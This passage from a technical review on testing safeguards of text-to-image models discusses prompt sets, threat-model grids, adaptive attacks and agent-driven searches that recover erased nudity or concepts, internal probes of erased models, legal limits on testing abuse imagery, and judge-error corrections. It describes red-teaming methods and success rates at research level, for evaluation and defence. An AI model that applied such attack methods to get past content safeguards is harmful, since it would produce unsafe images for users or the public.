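The prompts are also less varied than their large number suggests. Ten words made up 11% of all the words in the pool, and the sexual prompts were closer to one another in meaning than the prompts for any other harm. GPT-4o mini also disagreed with the prompts' makers about labels, and classed most of what they had labelled discrimination or bias as sexual content. Bavalatti and colleagues take this as a sign that the field needs shared definitions as well as a shared list of categories.

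### One model, six prompt sets

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba compared six prompt sets in *InGuard* (2026). They ran the pornographic prompts from each set through five openly released models without safeguards and had an automatic annotator flag the risky pictures. The table gives results for two of the models, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B and HunyuanImage-2.1.

| Prompt set | FLUX.2 | HunyuanImage | Origin of the prompts |
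|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 52.78% | 60.34% | Optimised against older Stable Diffusion models |
| RevGen | 30.50% | 76.92% | A model's descriptions of real pictures |
| Six-CD | 11.17% | 55.32% | Kept only if at least four of five trial pictures were unsafe |
| I2P | 3.21% | 12.77% | Users' prompts |
| T2ISafety | 2.96% | 19.15% | Users' prompts |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1.24% | 25.53% | Optimised against older Stable Diffusion models |

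A developer could truthfully advertise FLUX.2's rate of 1.24% while a critic cited its 52.78%. Both figures come from prompts that attackers' software had tuned on older models, so knowing that a test uses attack prompts does not predict its result. Such prompts often exploit quirks of one model and may have little effect on its successors, so a low rate on an old collection of them is weak evidence of safety.

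The choice of set can also change which model looks safest. FLUX.2 had the lowest rate of the five models on every set except Ring-A-Bell, where it had the second-highest. Chance may explain that exception. The other models' Ring-A-Bell rates of 44.83%, 50.00% and 60.34% match 26, 29 and 35 flagged pictures out of 58, and FLUX.2's 52.78% matches 19 out of 36. With samples that small, two or three pictures could change the order, but they could not produce the gap between 52.78% and 1.24%.

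The Alibaba researchers built their own set, RevGen, by having a model that can interpret pictures write English and Chinese prompts to reproduce real images from the internet. They graded the sexual and violent prompts by severity. RevGen led to more flagged pictures than any other set on four of the five models, though its prompts weren't optimised against any model. It is therefore useful for finding failures, but the goals behind its prompts come from internet pictures rather than from a sample of what users ask for.

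### Prompts that look harmless

Ordinary users sometimes get unsafe pictures they did not ask for, and a test made up only of openly harmful requests will miss these cases. *ART* (2024) presents software that searches for them. A language model writes a prompt, the image model draws it, and another model examines the picture and suggests a revision to the prompt. After 50 rounds, four text classifiers remove prompts that read as harmful. The image model then draws five pictures for each remaining prompt, and six image classifiers inspect them.

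Of all the prompts, 56% passed the text classifiers and led to at least one flagged picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 58% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 63% for Stable Diffusion XL. None of the models had any added safety modules. A single flag from any of the six classifiers on any of the five pictures counted as a success, so some of the successes were probably false alarms. But only 6% of 255 ordinary photo captions succeeded under the same rule with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so false alarms cannot explain most of the 56%.

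Neither figure measures the risk for a person who types an innocent request. The 56% is too high because the software was searching for prompts that fail, and photo captions differ from what people ask image generators to draw. The experiment does show that many innocently worded prompts can produce unsafe images. A prompt filter that reacts only to openly harmful wording would let all of them through, so a test needs to include some to check whether the other safeguards work.

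Harmless prompts also let testers measure how often a safeguard refuses legitimate requests. When Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a filter, it caught 90.8% of unsafe prompts but also flagged 54.8% of harmless ones. Plain captions make this part of the test too easy, so RevGen includes harmless prompts that come close to a forbidden subject, such as descriptions of characters that merely resemble a protected cartoon character.

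### Different kinds of generator

A safeguard's results on one kind of image model may not carry over to another. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal models, which process language and generate pictures within one system. With all external safeguards switched off, each model generated ten pictures for each of 1,184 prompts. The multimodal models generally produced more unsafe pictures. On a set of 30 long, detailed prompts, an automatic tool flagged 61.3% of the pictures from Janus Pro, compared with 28.0% and 20.0% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion.

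Much of the difference came from how well the models understood the prompts. Leng and colleagues took 50 complicated prompts from the internet forum 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures 80.0% of the time for the originals and 75.5% for the harmless versions. The worst multimodal models produced them about 5% of the time. The automatic tool labelled nearly all the garbled pictures safe.

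The effect was even stronger in Chinese. When the researchers translated the 30 long prompts, both versions of Stable Diffusion had an unsafe rate of zero because they could not interpret the text. The multimodal models VILA-U and Janus had rates of 24.3% and 18.3%. A safeguard tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Chinese prompts would therefore appear to work perfectly even if it did nothing.

This does not mean that diffusion models are safer as a class. HunyuanImage-2.1 also works by denoising, and the annotator judged 76.92% of its pictures for RevGen's pornographic prompts unsafe. As a control, testers should run harmless prompts of similar complexity for every language and model and count the usable pictures. If there are hardly any, testers can't learn anything about the safeguard from a low unsafe rate.

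### A grid of scenarios

A grid with one dimension for each test condition shows which scenarios a test has covered. Suppose a tester wants to cover the 14 subcategories of T2I-RiskyPrompt, four languages, three image models and the five types of attacker below. The last column shows an invented budget for each goal.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge of the safeguards | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user who means no harm | Finished pictures | None | 1 attempt |
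| User who asks openly for harmful pictures | Finished pictures | None | 1 attempt |
| Persistent outsider | Finished pictures and refusals | Public descriptions | 100 attempts |
| Well-informed outsider | Finished pictures and refusals | Full design | 10,000 attempts |
| Person with a copy of the system | Parameters and code | Full design | 24 hours of computing |

The grid has 14 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 840 cells. If the tester has 3,000 prompts and runs each on one model, the average cell gets fewer than four. That is too few to judge any single cell reliably, because even if half of all attacks succeed, three prompts will all fail one time in eight. Running every prompt on all three models would raise the average to almost 11 per cell, but would take 9,000 runs.

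The tester can still learn a good deal about pairs of conditions. If they spread 3,000 runs evenly, each combination of category and attacker gets about 43 runs, each combination of category and language gets 54, and each combination of attacker and language gets 150. The tester may then notice that a safeguard often fails on violent prompts in Hindi, but could easily miss a failure that occurs only with those prompts on the smallest model.

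An even spread is not always sensible, because some cells matter more than others. A tester may put half of the runs into scenarios that make up only 5% of the goal distribution, for example because failures there would do the most harm. Suppose that 20% of attacks succeed in those scenarios and 2% elsewhere. Simply pooling the runs gives a success rate of 11%. Weighting each group by its share of the goal distribution gives

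0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%.

Both group rates, the weights, and any empty cells belong in the published results. If a tester leaves out three of the four languages, the result applies only to the language tested, even if the other three would probably have given similar rates.

### Scenarios held back from development

A safeguard may work well against the attacks its developers used to build it and badly against others. Testers can check for this by holding back a whole category, type of attack, language or image model until the safeguard is finished. Splitting one collection of prompts at random is a weaker check, because most test prompts will then closely resemble prompts in the training data.

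Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, present a safeguard that uses part of a prompt's embedding to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. They trained the classifier on harmless captions, prompts from ART's collection and optimised prompts from MMA-Diffusion, and held out about a fifth of this data for testing. They also tested it on four other collections of attack prompts. The table shows the share of sexual prompts that the classifier let through on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

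| Kind of attack | Collection used in training | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to ART's prompts | 2.05% | I2P 5.48%, SneakyPrompt 2.78% |
| Similar to MMA-Diffusion's prompts | 1.12% | P4D 0.46%, Ring-A-Bell 0.01% |

The 0.01% presumably stands for zero. Other filters' rates on the Ring-A-Bell prompts, such as 0.82% and 1.65%, fit a set of 243 prompts, in which one miss would give a rate of 0.41%.

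The rates for the new collections are low, and much lower than those of most competing filters. OpenAI's moderation tool, for example, let through 91% of the sexual I2P prompts. But the new collections contain the same two kinds of attack as the training data, which also covered all seven categories of harm in the test. I2P is especially similar to the training data because ART's makers followed I2P's method and gathered their prompts from the same website. The experiment therefore shows that SafeGuider copes with new collections of familiar attacks. To learn about unfamiliar ones, the researchers could have trained one version without MMA-Diffusion-style prompts and tested it on those, then done the same with the other kind of attack.

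Qi and colleagues give 5.48% as the maximum success rate across their attack scenarios, but in their test with another image model, FLUX.1, the rate on the sexual I2P prompts was 6.44%. Both figures count only prompts that the classifier mistakes for safe ones. When SafeGuider recognises a prompt as unsafe, it edits the prompt and still returns a picture. For the sexual I2P prompts, this removed 83.33% of the nudity that a detector found in the unprotected model's pictures, so about a sixth remained. Users could therefore get unsafe pictures from more than 5.48% of unsafe prompts.

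The safety rates of 97.9% to 98.8% for Alibaba's safeguard, also called InGuard, call for similar caution. The researchers measured them on RevGen's test prompts, and the safeguard's classifiers had learned from other prompts from the same process. The two sets of prompts come from different source pictures, which rules out the most basic kind of overlap, but they share a style and a list of categories.

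Held-back scenarios lose their value once developers have seen the results and adjusted the safeguard. An outside evaluator can delay this by keeping some prompts secret and reporting only how often the safeguard blocks them.

### What testers may not generate

Testers have to leave out some scenarios because generating the pictures would be a crime. The clearest case is child sexual abuse imagery. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, and the second term includes realistic computer-generated pictures. A tester who gets a model to produce such a picture may therefore be committing an offence.

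In November 2025 the British government proposed a way around this problem. Ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate such material, and to check protections against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The proposal was an amendment to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Different parts of a British act often take effect on different dates, and the power to authorise testing protects only those who have an authorisation. Before generating anything in this category, a tester has to confirm that the necessary rules are in force and cover the organisation, the model and the material.

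Other parts of the act have made some tests legally riskier. The Ministry of Justice's guidance *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) sets out new pornography offences in England and Wales that cover possession as well as publication. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026), they took effect on 6 November and apply to certain pornographic images of strangulation, suffocation, simulated incest and sexualised minors. A tester who stores generated pictures to judge later needs legal advice on these offences, even if every prompt asks for adults.

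Permission given in one country may not be valid in another. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, discusses differences between American and British law on AI-made abuse images. Such differences matter when a team designs a test in one country and runs it on servers in another.

Testers without an authorisation can still test the prompt filter by disconnecting the image generator, sending written requests and counting the refusals. The result covers only the filter, so the corresponding cells for the image model and the image checker should be marked "not tested" rather than "no failures found". Software that tries thousands of prompts in other categories can also produce prompts in this one, so automated attacks need a block that stops those prompts before any picture is generated.

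### What a system card discloses

Companies often publish their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 partly specifies all three components of a threat model. It defines a successful attack, describes the fixed set of test prompts, and names the model version and the safeguards that were active.

The overall rate of 1.09% for the Sunburst version depends on the mix of categories in that set. The rate for sexual content was 0.52%, so at least one other category must have been above 1.09%. The remaining prompts would average 1.66% if half of the set were sexual, and 1.15% if a tenth were. Readers who want to apply the results to a different mix need the rate and the number of prompts for every category.

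## Testing with attackers who adapt to the safeguard

Even in well-chosen scenarios, a fixed list of old attack prompts can make a model look safer than it is. Developers may have tuned the safeguard to similar prompts, and the list's makers usually optimised the prompts against other models. A determined attacker studies the safeguard they face. Testers imitate this with an adaptive attack, which they design or tune using what they know about the safeguard.

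In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased nudity. Two of their three attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, use the erased model to search for prompts, so they adapt to its weights. The third, Ring-A-Bell, prepares its prompts without using the erased model. The table gives the attack success rates for five erasure methods.

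| Erasure method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 33.10% | 79.58% | 93.62% |
| RECE | 13.38% | 72.54% | 87.32% |
| AdvUnlearn | 59.86% | 64.79% | 80.14% |
| STEREO | 7.04% | 14.08% | 45.77% |
| AEGIS | 3.52% | 8.45% | 12.06% |

RECE is far safer than AdvUnlearn when judged by Ring-A-Bell alone, but it is weaker than AdvUnlearn under both attacks that use the erased model.

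AEGIS, the researchers' own method, did best against all three attacks. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that testing a defence with the same attack used to train it is likely to overestimate the defence. AEGIS is trained against prompts that make the erased model behave as the original does when asked for nudity, and the researchers describe prompt attacks in general as having the same goal. A low success rate for such attacks is therefore weaker evidence than a low rate for an unrelated adaptive attack would be.

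Researchers have documented such problems for longer in image classifiers. Attackers make tiny changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. They usually find these changes by following the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to attackers, but tiny changes could still fool the classifier. New attacks that worked around the useless gradients broke six of these defences completely and one partially.

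By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all 13 defences they examined. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack adapted to a different defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report Google DeepMind's tests of its language model Gemini against malicious instructions hidden in emails and other data. Small changes to an attack defeated many defences that had done well on a fixed set of tests.

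### Counting the cases that any attack breaks

Averaging the success rates of several attacks hides how much they achieve together. Carlini and colleagues recommend going through the results case by case and counting a case as broken if any attack in the set breaks it. For n cases, let s(a, i) be 1 if attack a breaks case i and 0 if it does not. The combined rate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ maxₐ s(a, i).

Suppose three attacks each break 10 of 100 cases, and no two break the same one. The average and highest success rates are both 10%, but together the attacks break 30 cases, so the combined rate is 30%. If all three broke the same 10 cases, the combined rate would be 10%. The combined rate always lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates. RECE's three rates in the table average 58%, but if the attacks pursued the same goals, the combined rate was at least 87%.

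This rule suits an attacker who can try one method, look at the picture and switch to another. Combining three attacks of 100 requests each assumes an attacker who can make 300 requests, so the result does not apply to a service that closes accounts after 50. Each added attack also gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of attempts, independently of one another, three useless attacks will have a combined measured success rate of about 6%.

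Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robustness than the model's makers had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10%. AutoAttack is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, describes running it on 1,024 pictures per model. But Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum test. Developers can tune a defence to a standard set because it is a fixed list. The attacks in the set also need to differ in kind, because close variants of one attack tend to break the same cases.

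### Setting up the attacker

Besides the attacker's access, knowledge and budget, an adaptive test needs a rule for when the search stops.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by using the system. A random seed generated anew for each picture meets both conditions, but a secret list of blocked words does not, because a patient attacker can learn much of it from the refusals.

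Testers should have the kind of access that the developer's claim covers. If a developer claims only that prompts sent to an online service cannot produce nudity, producing it by editing the model's weights does not refute the claim. Within the claim's limits, testers should attack the complete system, because the image checker may still block the image from a prompt that gets past the filter.

Testers should set a numerical budget in advance, such as 10,000 requests per goal. They can reasonably end the search for each goal at the first confirmed success or when the budget runs out. Testers who give up early because nothing seems to work will underestimate the risk.

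A search can be weak even with a large budget. Croce and Hein found that the standard attack on image classifiers often stopped improving after a few steps. Plotting the success rate against the number of requests is therefore useful. If 4% of goals succeed after 5,000 requests and 9% after 10,000, the search was still improving when it ended, so 9% is only a lower limit on that attacker's success rate. A flat curve is a better sign, but the curve also flattens when the search gets stuck.

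*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a paper on training methods, applies the same search procedure to every model and limits its claims to the worst case that the procedure found. It measures an attack's strength by the damage it does to a baseline model, then compares how quickly each model's worst case grows as the attacks get stronger. Safeguard testers could likewise report the attack's success rate against the unprotected model.

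### Signs of a weak search

When an attack fails, the safeguard may be strong or the attack may be poor. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that poor attacks are hard to detect even in adaptive testing. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list warning signs of a poor attack on image classifiers, and most of them carry over to image generators.

| Result | Why it suggests a weak search |
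|---|---|
| The adaptive attack does no better than the fixed list | An attacker who knows the safeguard can also use the old prompts |
| An attacker with the model's parameters does worse than one who sees only pictures | The first attacker can do everything the second can |
| Plain requests or random prompts succeed where the search fails | A search should at least match simple methods |
| Looser limits, such as longer prompts, bring no more successes | The attacker has more options and loses none |
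| The attack also fails against the unprotected model | The safeguard cannot be the reason |

Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from unsafe content during denoising, may be a real example of the third sign. Meng and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 3% for it under the SneakyPrompt attack. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, used four openly explicit prompts and found nudity in 85.5% of 1,500 pictures. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and perhaps different settings, but an attack that produces unsafe pictures far less often than openly explicit prompts do is a poor measure of safety.

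The first sign is ambiguous when both rates are close to zero, since a very good safeguard would give the same result. Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking models that the tester has deliberately broken. For an image generator, a tester could make a copy of the system with a known gap in its filter and check whether the search finds the gap. If the search misses it, failing to find unsafe prompts that get through the real system is only weak evidence that the safeguard works.

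In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted weak cases in image classifiers. They gave 1% of the training pictures a wrong label, choosing pictures close to the border between two labels. After training, they tried to restore the correct label by changing the pixels slightly. With one standard defence, this worked for 91.10% of the planted pictures whose wrong label the classifier had learned, whereas the ordinary attack success rate was 36.82%. A moderate average can therefore hide a group of very weak cases, although 91% is not a corrected estimate for ordinary pictures, because the planted cases were designed to be easy to attack.

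Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, using a system called STACE. One language-model agent proposes a way to test a model that has had a concept erased, another criticises the proposal, and a third writes the code for it. The agents consult summaries of published research and the results of earlier rounds. For each of ten concepts erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they made ten proposals and generated ten pictures per proposal.

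The erased concept appeared in 51.1% of STACE's pictures. The paper gives an average of 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell, the best older method, but the ten results behind that figure average 48.9%. Using the higher average would reduce STACE's lead from about five percentage points to two. STACE was better at recovering artistic styles and cartoon characters. For nudity it reached 67%, compared with 84% for Ring-A-Bell, and for violence 20%, compared with 69% for JailFuzzer, an earlier system that also uses language models. The methods attacked the same erased models, so STACE's low rate for violence reflects a weak search rather than successful erasure. Taking the best method for each concept gives an average of 62.2%.

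Software faults can also make a model look safe. When Xue and colleagues strengthened the erasure by training for 500 epochs instead of 200, the share of proposals that recovered the concept at least once fell from 68% to 39%. But the share that ran successfully also fell, from 92% to 71%. Among proposals that ran, the share that recovered the concept fell less, from roughly 74% to 55%.

Even so, STACE found at least one failure in every combination of concept and erasure method except Superman erased with MACE. Each successful proposal cost about 19 US cents, so testers can afford much longer searches.

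### Looking for the concept inside an erased model

Searching through prompts tests one way of bringing an erased concept back. Lu et al. use several independent tests to distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes much less likely to draw the concept however someone steers it.

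The researchers erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one probe, software searches for a prompt that brings back the erased concept, and in another it adjusts an embedding directly. In a third, the original model carries out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finishes the picture. A fourth adds extra noise during denoising, repeats this several times and keeps the picture closest to the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

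| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Prompt search | Adjusted embedding | Half-made picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
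| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

With plain prompts, all six methods appear to work. Under the prompt search, RECE looks almost as good as gradient ascent, but an adjusted embedding brings the concept back in 58.2% of RECE's pictures and only 0.6% of gradient ascent's. UCE and ESD-u behave as if they steer the model away from the concept, while gradient ascent behaves as if it removes the concept. STEREO and Task Vector don't fit either description neatly. The methods that resisted the probes best also damaged unrelated concepts the most.

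In a fifth probe, the model fills in a hidden part of a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, even gradient ascent. But it scored the whole picture, including the part that was never hidden, so these rates are weak evidence that the concept survived. None of the 13 concepts was NSFW, and Lu et al. leave abstract ideas such as violence for later work.

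Zhu measures how hard it is to push an erased model into drawing the concept. Software adds a small push at each denoising step and searches for the smallest total effort that produces a picture in which two detectors recognise the concept. In theory, the minimum effort, called the barrier, equals

B = −ln P,

where P is the probability that the model draws the concept without a push. If P is 1%, B is about 4.6. Zhu then generated 1,500 pictures per model without any push and had other detectors count the concept.

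As expected, the models with higher barriers showed nudity less often. UCE had a barrier of 3.9 and showed nudity in 16.4% of pictures, ESD had 75.5 and 9.8%, and RECE had 224.5 and 1.4%. The same pattern held in all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept.

However, the barriers cannot be used as probabilities. A barrier of 224.5 would mean a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁸, whereas a true rate of 1.4% corresponds to a barrier of 4.3, so Zhu makes claims only about the ranking. The software can also miss easier routes, and barriers fell by about 40% when Zhu raised its budget from 60 to 150. A high barrier may therefore mean only that the search missed an easy route, although a low barrier does show that one exists.

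Zhu also found that some models with a high barrier had low resistance to prompt attacks. RECE may be an example. It had the highest barrier for nudity and rarely produced any when Zhu asked for it openly, but in Li and colleagues' tests P4D succeeded against it for 87% of goals.

Zhu also used the audit to repair UCE by finding the routes back to nudity and removing them from the model. Nudity then fell from 16.2% to none in 1,500 new pictures. The repair and the final test used different random seeds, so the result is good evidence about new seeds but little evidence about new wording.

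In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined individual features inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. They ran the original and erased models on matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, and identified features that responded to the cat in the original model but more weakly in the erased one. They then added the original model's values for these features to the erased model's activity while it drew scenes they had not used to identify the features.

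The researchers planned to test 78 combinations of 13 concepts and six erasure methods, and 67 had enough suitable examples. In 40 of those 67, the concept came back clearly more often than when the researchers added random features of matching size. This happened in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted subjects.

Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had reused test scenes while making design choices and counted a combination as a success if either of two selection rules worked. In a fresh test with settings fixed beforehand, cats erased with UCE came back in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with none of 48 for random features. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rate is far below the 76% in the exploratory results for the same combination. In a pilot with a different image model, an erased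 dog breed came back in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for random features, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### From an internal trace to a user's prompt

When a probe succeeds, the erased model can still draw the concept if its internal activity is changed in certain ways, though there may be no prompt that has the same effect. A successful probe matters most if a developer releases the model openly and claims that the concept is gone, because anyone with a copy can alter its internal activity.

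People who use an online service can only enter prompts, which produce a very large but finite set of embeddings. Software that adjusts the embedding directly can also reach all the points in between. RECE's results are consistent with this difference, with 58.2% for adjusted embeddings and 7.2% for the prompt search. A better prompt search might narrow the gap, but the embedding result does not guarantee that it would.

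Some probes also supply the missing information. After ten denoising steps, a half-made picture may already contain the outline of the concept. Shi and colleagues found that the values from the original model could make the erased model draw the concept even when the prompt did not mention it, so this result does not show how much the erased model had retained. Running the probe on a model that never learned the concept would be a useful control. If the concept appears there too, the probe must have supplied it.

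The practical risk depends on what the attacker already has. The audit by Shi and colleagues requires the original model, and anyone who has that can generate the pictures without using the erased one. If the developer keeps the original private, outsiders can't run this audit or the probe that uses half-made pictures, but they can still adjust embeddings or add noise. For an online service, a successful probe is mainly a reason to search harder for prompts that bring back the same concept.

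### What one success or a failed search proves

The claim that a model blocks every unsafe prompt is easier to refute than to establish, and Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for image classifiers. One unsafe picture refutes the claim if the attack stayed within its threat model and others can reproduce the result. Testers need to save the prompt, seed, settings, software version and picture. If a service hides its seeds, they may have to send the same prompt many times.

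Showing that a safeguard fails to block every unsafe prompt often takes no attack. When Shi and colleagues checked their concept-erased models before the audit, about a fifth of the combinations of plain prompt and seed still produced the erased concept.

A single counterexample inside the certified region also disproves a certificate, as Jung and Szyller point out, whereas a reported success rate already allows for failures.

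If a strong adaptive search finds no failure, that is useful evidence that an ordinary user is also unlikely to run into one by accident. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a search that uses knowledge of the system may find one quickly.

Testing gives evidence only about attackers whose access, knowledge, methods and budgets are similar to the testers', so an attacker with a new method could still succeed on the first day. Careful testers might report that they knew the full design but saw only pictures and refusals, and that they found no unsafe picture for any of 400 goals with 10,000 requests per goal. They could add that the same search succeeded for 390 of those goals without the safeguard, and that it found 18 of 20 weaknesses planted in a test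 copy.

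## Deciding which pictures count as unsafe

When testers report that a search found no unsafe pictures, they mean that their judge recognised none. Every judge makes mistakes, and these mistakes matter most when the safeguard is good, because unsafe pictures are then rare. If one picture in 1,000 is unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the judge will raise about 20 false alarms for each unsafe picture.

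### What the usual judges miss

Most nudity tests use NudeNet, a program that looks for exposed body parts and gives each one a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers decide which labels count and how high the score must be, and their choices vary widely. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), any exposed body part with a score above 0.45 counts as nudity. In *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), the threshold is 0.6 and nine labels count, including feet, armpits and bellies. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), the threshold is 0.7 and only four labels count: female breasts, female genitals, male genitals and the anus, so bare buttocks do not count as nudity.

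The choice of which body parts count as nudity can change which safeguard looks better. In the I2P nudity counts that Xiong and colleagues published, Safe Latent Diffusion has 149 detections and the erasure method UCE has 165. If only genitals and female breasts count, Safe Latent Diffusion has 72 and UCE has 34.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NudeNet also often flags censored or non-explicit pictures by mistake. A higher threshold, such as the 0.8 used in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), reduces these false alarms but misses more nudity.

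*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a nudity detector by hand on pictures chosen for their clear nudity. The detector missed 11.94% of the exposed body parts in generated pictures, and 21.06% and 24.78% in two other sets. The share of pictures it missed entirely should be lower, because finding one body part is enough to flag a picture.

Other programs look for unsafe content in general. Q16 uses CLIP to compare a picture with two learned descriptions, one of acceptable and one of inappropriate content. Stable Diffusion's official image checker also uses CLIP. It flags a picture that comes close to any concept on its list, as *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) explains, but it can easily miss harms not on the list. Some testers combine programs. *SHIFT* (2026) counts a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or any of nine NudeNet labels flags it. This catches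 more unsafe pictures but adds NudeNet's false alarms to Q16's, so a harmless picture of bare feet can count as inappropriate.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) labelled about 10,000 pictures using 11 categories of unsafe content. It tested five conventional classifiers, including Q16 and NudeNet, and several vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture. Classifiers trained only on real-world pictures tended to do worse on AI-generated ones. A classifier's accuracy on real-world pictures is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on an image generator's output.

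A vision-language model can apply a written rule and take the whole scene into account. Xiang and colleagues used a judge built on one such model, LLaVA-Guard, to decide whether a picture shows recognisable explicit nudity, because NudeNet raised false alarms. These judges can still miss nudity when the surroundings change.

People can apply a new rule without retraining and can explain their decisions. But they disagree about borderline pictures, and looking at thousands of disturbing images is slow and unpleasant. Programs therefore usually do most of the judging, and people check a sample. In a small check for *SHIFT*, two people each looked for an object in 120 pictures per concept, without knowing whether the model had its safeguard switched on. The paper gives the average of their results. With an average of 50%, they could have agreed about every picture, or one could have seen the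 object in 70% of pictures and the other in 30%. Testers should therefore also publish how often the raters agreed.

### Correcting the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of unsafe pictures that the judge catches. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of safe pictures that it wrongly flags. If a is the true share of unsafe pictures, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

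m = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The first term is the contribution of unsafe pictures that the judge catches, and the second is the contribution of false alarms. Solving for a gives

a = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. The correction that appeared earlier with randomised smoothing assumes that the judge errs at the same rate, e, in both directions, so it is the special case where TPR is 1 − e and FPR is e.

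Suppose that a judge catches 80% of unsafe pictures, wrongly flags 2% of safe ones and gives a measured rate of 5%. The true rate is then about

(0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 3.8%.

Now suppose the attack produces unusual pictures, and the judge catches only 40% of the unsafe ones. If the judge still wrongly flags 2% of safe pictures, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of about 7.9%. If the judge instead catches 80% of unsafe pictures but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a perfectly safe system would produce the same measured rate.

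*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction works only if the judge is better than guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR. If the two rates are close, small measurement errors cause large errors in the corrected rate. With a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 30%, raising the measured rate by one percentage point raises the corrected rate by ten.

The error rates also have to come from enough examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, one of a judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples. When the researchers used it to correct four rates, three came out below zero. A negative rate suggests that chance has distorted the result or that the error rates don't fit the pictures being judged.

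The formula above assumes one picture per goal. False alarms accumulate if an attacker can make many attempts at the same goal. With an FPR of 2% and independent errors, a judge will wrongly flag at least one of 100 safe pictures 87% of the time. Search software that stops at the first flagged picture may therefore collect mostly false alarms. Someone should check each apparent success before the search for that goal ends.

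### Equal accuracy does not mean equal errors

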